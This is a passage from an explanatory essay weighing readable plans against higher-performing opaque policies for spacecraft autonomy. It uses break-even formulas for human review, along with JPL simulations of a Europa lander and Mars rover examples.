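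Ben-Haim asks where a team would get these probabilities. He suggests instead that the team set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can fall furthest below its estimate, measured in typical errors, and still meet that minimum. If the minimum is 4 points, drilling can fall short of its estimate by 6 points, or one typical error, and the panorama by 2 points, or two typical errors, so the team would again choose the panorama.

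A computer can apply either correction to a policy that nobody can read. So although the optimiser's curse is a good reason to distrust a policy's claimed advantage, it is a reason to prefer readable plans only if readers catch errors that these corrections miss.

### Break-even on the rover's afternoon

How much better readers would have to be depends on how much performance is at stake. On the rover's afternoon, the plan with one branch earns 5.4 points on average and the optimal policy earns 6.3. That policy is only three lines long, but here it stands for a table that nobody can read.

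Let $q$ be the probability that the model contains a dangerous error, $L$ the loss if nobody catches it, and $c$ the chance that review does. Each option is then worth its expected reward minus $q(1-c)L$, so the readable plan is better when

$$qL\,(c_{\text{plan}} - c_{\text{policy}}) > 0.9.$$

The left-hand side is the most that a team should pay, in points, for the better review. If an uncaught error loses 100 points, and reviewers catch it 90 per cent of the time in the plan and 50 per cent of the time in the policy, then the plan is better when $q$ is above 2.25 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer changes greatly with them:

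| Loss $L$ | Caught in the plan | Caught in the policy | Plan is better if $q$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 2.25% |
| 100 | 60% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | Never |
| 10,000 | 90% | 50% | 0.0225% |

However large the loss from an error would be, a readable plan has an advantage over the policy only if reviewers catch more errors in it. A team can't simply assume that reviewers will catch, say, 90 per cent of errors, because the people Siu and colleagues tested often approved specifications that allowed failure.

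Reviewers can also reject sound plans. If they needlessly replace the one-branch plan with the short image one time in ten, the team loses another 0.24 points per afternoon, and the threshold in the first row rises to about 2.8 per cent. If the optimiser's curse accounts for half of the policy's apparent advantage, only 0.45 points are at stake and the threshold falls to about 1.1 per cent. A run-time monitor that stopped nine in ten of the errors that reviewers missed would raise the first-row threshold to 22.5 per cent.

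The formula assumes that the same error can affect both options, but a large policy may rely on parts of the model that a short plan never uses. Suppose a dangerous error affects the policy 4 per cent of the time and the plan 2 per cent, and reviewers catch half of the errors in each. The plan then avoids one more point of expected loss, just enough to make it the better choice. This advantage comes from the plan's simplicity, so the team would have it even if nobody read the plan.

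### Finding the cause of a failure

People who understand a plan may also repair it faster. Topcu and colleagues call the ability to trace the root cause of a failure critical for autonomous systems. In a short plan, the mistaken assumption behind a bad action may be obvious. With a policy table, an engineer can look up the entry that produced the action but may still have to work back through the model to find out why it is there.

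Suppose a fault loses 3 points every afternoon until somebody finds it. If finding it takes two afternoons with a readable plan and ten with an opaque policy, the readable plan saves 24 points per fault. If the readable plan otherwise scores 0.9 points less per afternoon, faster diagnosis alone would justify it only if such faults occurred more than about once every 27 afternoons. When the first failure ends the mission, faster diagnosis doesn't help that mission, though it may help the next one.

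### A lander that cannot wait

The argument against accepting lower performance is that it can make a mission fail. For example, JPL has studied a proposed lander for Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, that would dig below the radiation-sterilised surface layer, collect at least three samples, look for signs of life in them and send the results to Earth. Its battery could not be recharged, and it would be out of contact for more than 42 of every 84 hours. A sample is of almost no use until its data reach Earth, so if the lander ran out of energy just before transmitting, the work on that sample would be wasted.

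In *Using Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Model Parameter Updates to Address Environmental Uncertainty*, Wang, Russino and colleagues (2020) assigned points to samples and transmissions and simulated four ways of running the mission, 50 times each. They varied each task's energy use at random and introduced model error by letting the true average energy use for collecting a sample differ from the planner's figure.

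| Strategy | Mean utility | Median utility |
|---|---|---|
| Static plan | 1,325 | 1,585 |
| Fixed plan with flexible execution | 4,195 | 3,911 |
| Flexible execution and regular replanning | 4,027 | 4,185 |
| The same, with updates to the model | 4,327 | 4,372 |

For each task, the static plan set aside the average energy use plus two standard deviations. That left enough for only one sample, and some runs still exceeded their energy allowance and earned nothing. The other strategies could drop these margins and aim for three samples. On average, the static plan earned less than a third as much as the best strategy.

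But this is mainly evidence against rigid plans. Under flexible execution, the lander still follows a plan made on the ground, and its software only adjusts start times and energy use. Switching from the static plan to flexible execution accounts for 2,870 of the 3,002 points between the static plan and the best strategy, so a team that insisted on reading the plan first could still get most of the gain.

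Replanning did not clearly change the average result, but it made very poor results less common. When energy ran low, the planner sent compressed data instead of risking the final transmission. A team with only one lander might reasonably prefer replanning even if it slightly lowered the average result.

### What it costs to wait for Earth

The static plan in that experiment ran without the help from the ground that a real Mars rover gets. *Analyzing the Efficacy of Flexible Execution, Replanning, and Plan Optimization* (Wang, Russino and colleagues, 2022) added a strategy in which the lander stops after a failure and waits for people to fix it. Each task had a 10 per cent chance of failing. Flexible execution, which can delay or retry a task, could deal with 30 per cent of the failures, and replanning with 60 per cent of the rest. The ground team had to handle the remainder.

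The researchers also derived formulas to predict the results. *A Utility-Driven Approach to Onboard Scheduling and Execution* (Russino, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later corrected the formula for the static plan. In the table, $b$ is the energy in the battery, $n$ the number of tasks, $e$ the energy each task uses, $w$ the energy lost while waiting for Earth and $r$ the energy used by replanning. One unit of utility is what the lander earns per unit of energy. The last column uses the illustrative values $b$ = 100, $n$ = 50, $e$ = 2, $w$ = 5 and $r$ = 1.

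| Strategy | Predicted utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static plan, which ends at the first failure | $\min(b,\ 9e)$ | 18 |
| Static plan with ground recovery | $b - 0.1\,nw$ | 75 |
| Flexible execution | $b - 0.07\,nw$ | 82.5 |
| Replanning | $b - 0.028\,nw - 0.042\,nr$, plus any gain from new discoveries | 90.9 or more |

The average results from 50 simulations of each strategy had the same order. The example shows why a team should separate the performance lost by using a readable plan from the performance lost while waiting for people to read it. Ground recovery saves most of the mission, and how far it falls behind replanning depends largely on $w$. If waiting used only 1 unit of energy, ground recovery would earn 95 and replanning 96.5, before counting any discoveries.

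Small differences in energy could also matter a lot or hardly at all. When tasks used 10 per cent more energy than the planner expected, the ground-recovery strategy did about as well as before. When they used 10 per cent less, it did considerably better, because the lander could complete another sampling cycle. A team therefore can't assume that holding back 10 per cent of the lander's energy as a precaution will reduce its scientific output by 10 per cent.

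The simulation leaves out much of the case for human review. The right recovery method always works, and a failed task never damages the hardware, so the planner cannot wreck the lander through a mistake that a person would have spotted. The study measures the performance at stake in the break-even formula but provides little information about $q$, $L$ or $c$.

Russino and colleagues later ran a fuller prototype through twelve simulated scenarios. In one, the battery suddenly fell to 10 per cent of its charge, and in another the data rate dropped to a tenth of normal. The planner met most of the success criteria. The tests also showed that the software assigned some tasks different values from those its designers had intended, and that its limits on what data it could send were partly wrong. Advocates of readable plans hope a reader will notice mistakes like these, but here the researchers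 found them through simulation.

As a compromise, the prototype also lets operators set "ground hold" checkpoints, where the lander stops sampling until they approve the next step, or remove them and let it continue alone. One of its sampling rules is short and easy to understand: the lander takes up to three samples from a site but moves to another after the first negative result. Even so, Russino and colleagues warn that, in return for more science, teams will see less of how the software makes decisions and have less influence over particular actions.

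### Planning for a wrong forecast

These strategies mostly react after something has gone differently from the plan. JPL describes more experimental, decision-theoretic work on testing each plan in advance with more or less energy than predicted, and favoring plans that do well in all these cases.

Suppose one plan collects all its samples before transmitting and earns 12 points, or nothing if energy is lower than predicted. Another transmits after each sample and earns 10 points, or 7 if energy is lower than predicted. A planner that considers only the predicted energy level picks the first plan. If energy is equally likely to be lower than predicted, as predicted, or higher, the first plan averages 8 points and the second 9, so a planner that considers all three cases picks the second.

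This protects the lander against model errors without anyone having to read the plan, but only against errors the engineers thought to include. Testing different energy levels will not reveal that the drill cannot penetrate the ice.

Wagner (2023) describes an autonomy prototype for comparing planners in simulation and on hardware, and argues that such software must demonstrate its abilities before anyone will trust it with critical planning. In July 2022, a JPL team took a lander mock-up to Matanuska Glacier in Alaska. Bowkett, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Demonstration of Autonomous Sampling Techniques in an Icy Moon Terrestrial Analog* that the system found possible sampling sites and judged which ones it could use without supervision. Chien lists decision-theoretic planning alongside these trials. The trials are evidence that the robot can choose and collect samples on real ice,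 but they did not measure how much science a mission would lose by giving people more control.

Bowkett told The Debrief that the lander is only a concept and that NASA has not funded it as a mission. He said the design is unusually autonomous because the mission would be short, the lander would rely on batteries, and communicating with Earth would take power.

### Understanding as an end

So far, understanding has been a means to reliability. If testing, proof or a monitor could prevent the same errors with less loss of performance, a team would have no reason to sacrifice performance for readability. Teams sometimes give up performance specifically for verification, as Perseverance's did when it gave up a more efficient planning window to keep its software simpler to check.

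Some people also value understanding for its own sake. An official who approves a risky plan may owe others an account of the reasons, and people exposed to a risk may have a right to know what they are accepting. Better test results would not remove these obligations. In the break-even formula, they add a term $A$ for what the understanding itself is worth:

$$qL\,(c_{\text{plan}} - c_{\text{policy}}) + A > 0.9.$$

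Even if review works no better on the readable plan, the team should still choose that plan when $A$ is above 0.9. No experiment can determine $A$, because it represents what people owe one another.

On Mars, $A$ is probably small. The risk falls mainly on an agency and scientists who chose to take it, and they can account for their choice without reading every entry in a policy. They need to explain who set the rewards, what the tests covered and why they accepted the remaining risk.

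The ventilator study by Grand-Clément and colleagues is a harder case. A doctor can tell a family that the hospital refuses ventilators to patients above a certain score, but a more complicated policy would be difficult to explain. In their simulation, though, the readable rule led to 5.6 more deaths than the optimal policy. The patients who would have lived under the optimal policy also have a claim, even though nobody can identify them in advance. Topcu and colleagues recognise a similar tension in regulation, where weak requirements put the public at risk now, but excessive ones can hold back innovations that would protect people later.

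### When the balance shifts

How much performance is worth giving up for understanding depends on the decision, so the two shouldn't get equal weight in every situation. Mars teams can review a plan while the rover waits for its next commands, so careful reading causes relatively little delay. A Europa lander uses up its battery while it waits. If it could survive for 30 days and waited 42 hours for approval on four occasions, it would spend 7 days, or nearly a quarter of its life, waiting. Its team would do better to review the lander's rules before launch and have it wait for approval only on a few important decisions.

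Understanding is usually worth lost performance when a decision can't be undone. If a rover takes a poor picture, it can take another the next day, so $L$ is small and a modest gain in performance may justify an opaque scheduler. But when the rover drives onto sand that might trap it, even a small chance of an uncaught error can outweigh a large gain. Operators on the same mission can use the opaque scheduler for pictures and require a readable plan for crossing the sand.

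A poor model makes dangerous errors more likely, but this strengthens the case for human review only if the reviewers know something the model leaves out, as engineers with long experience of a drill may. Nobody has dug into Europa, so an engineer reading the lander's plan may not be able to estimate the energy needed to dig a trench any more accurately than the model does. The first attempt will reveal more than another week of review, and the lander can use the result at once if its software can update the model and replan.

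Repetition can favour either plan. If a team reviews a plan once and then uses it for 100 afternoons, choosing the readable plan loses 90 points of performance in total. If the model contains a single error that would lose 100 points, the better review saves at most 40, so the readable plan is not worth the lost performance even if the error is certain. If the error would destroy a rover worth 10,000 points, the readable plan is again better when $q$ is above 2.25 per cent. When every afternoon brings new terrain and a new chance of error, the team has to make the original comparison each day.

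Repeated trials can also partly replace understanding. After 300 independent trials without a failure, a team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, whether or not anyone can read the policy. That suits a satellite that takes thousands of pictures, where losing a few is acceptable. A team planning a single landing on Europa could run 300 simulations, but all of them would be based on the same guess about the ice.
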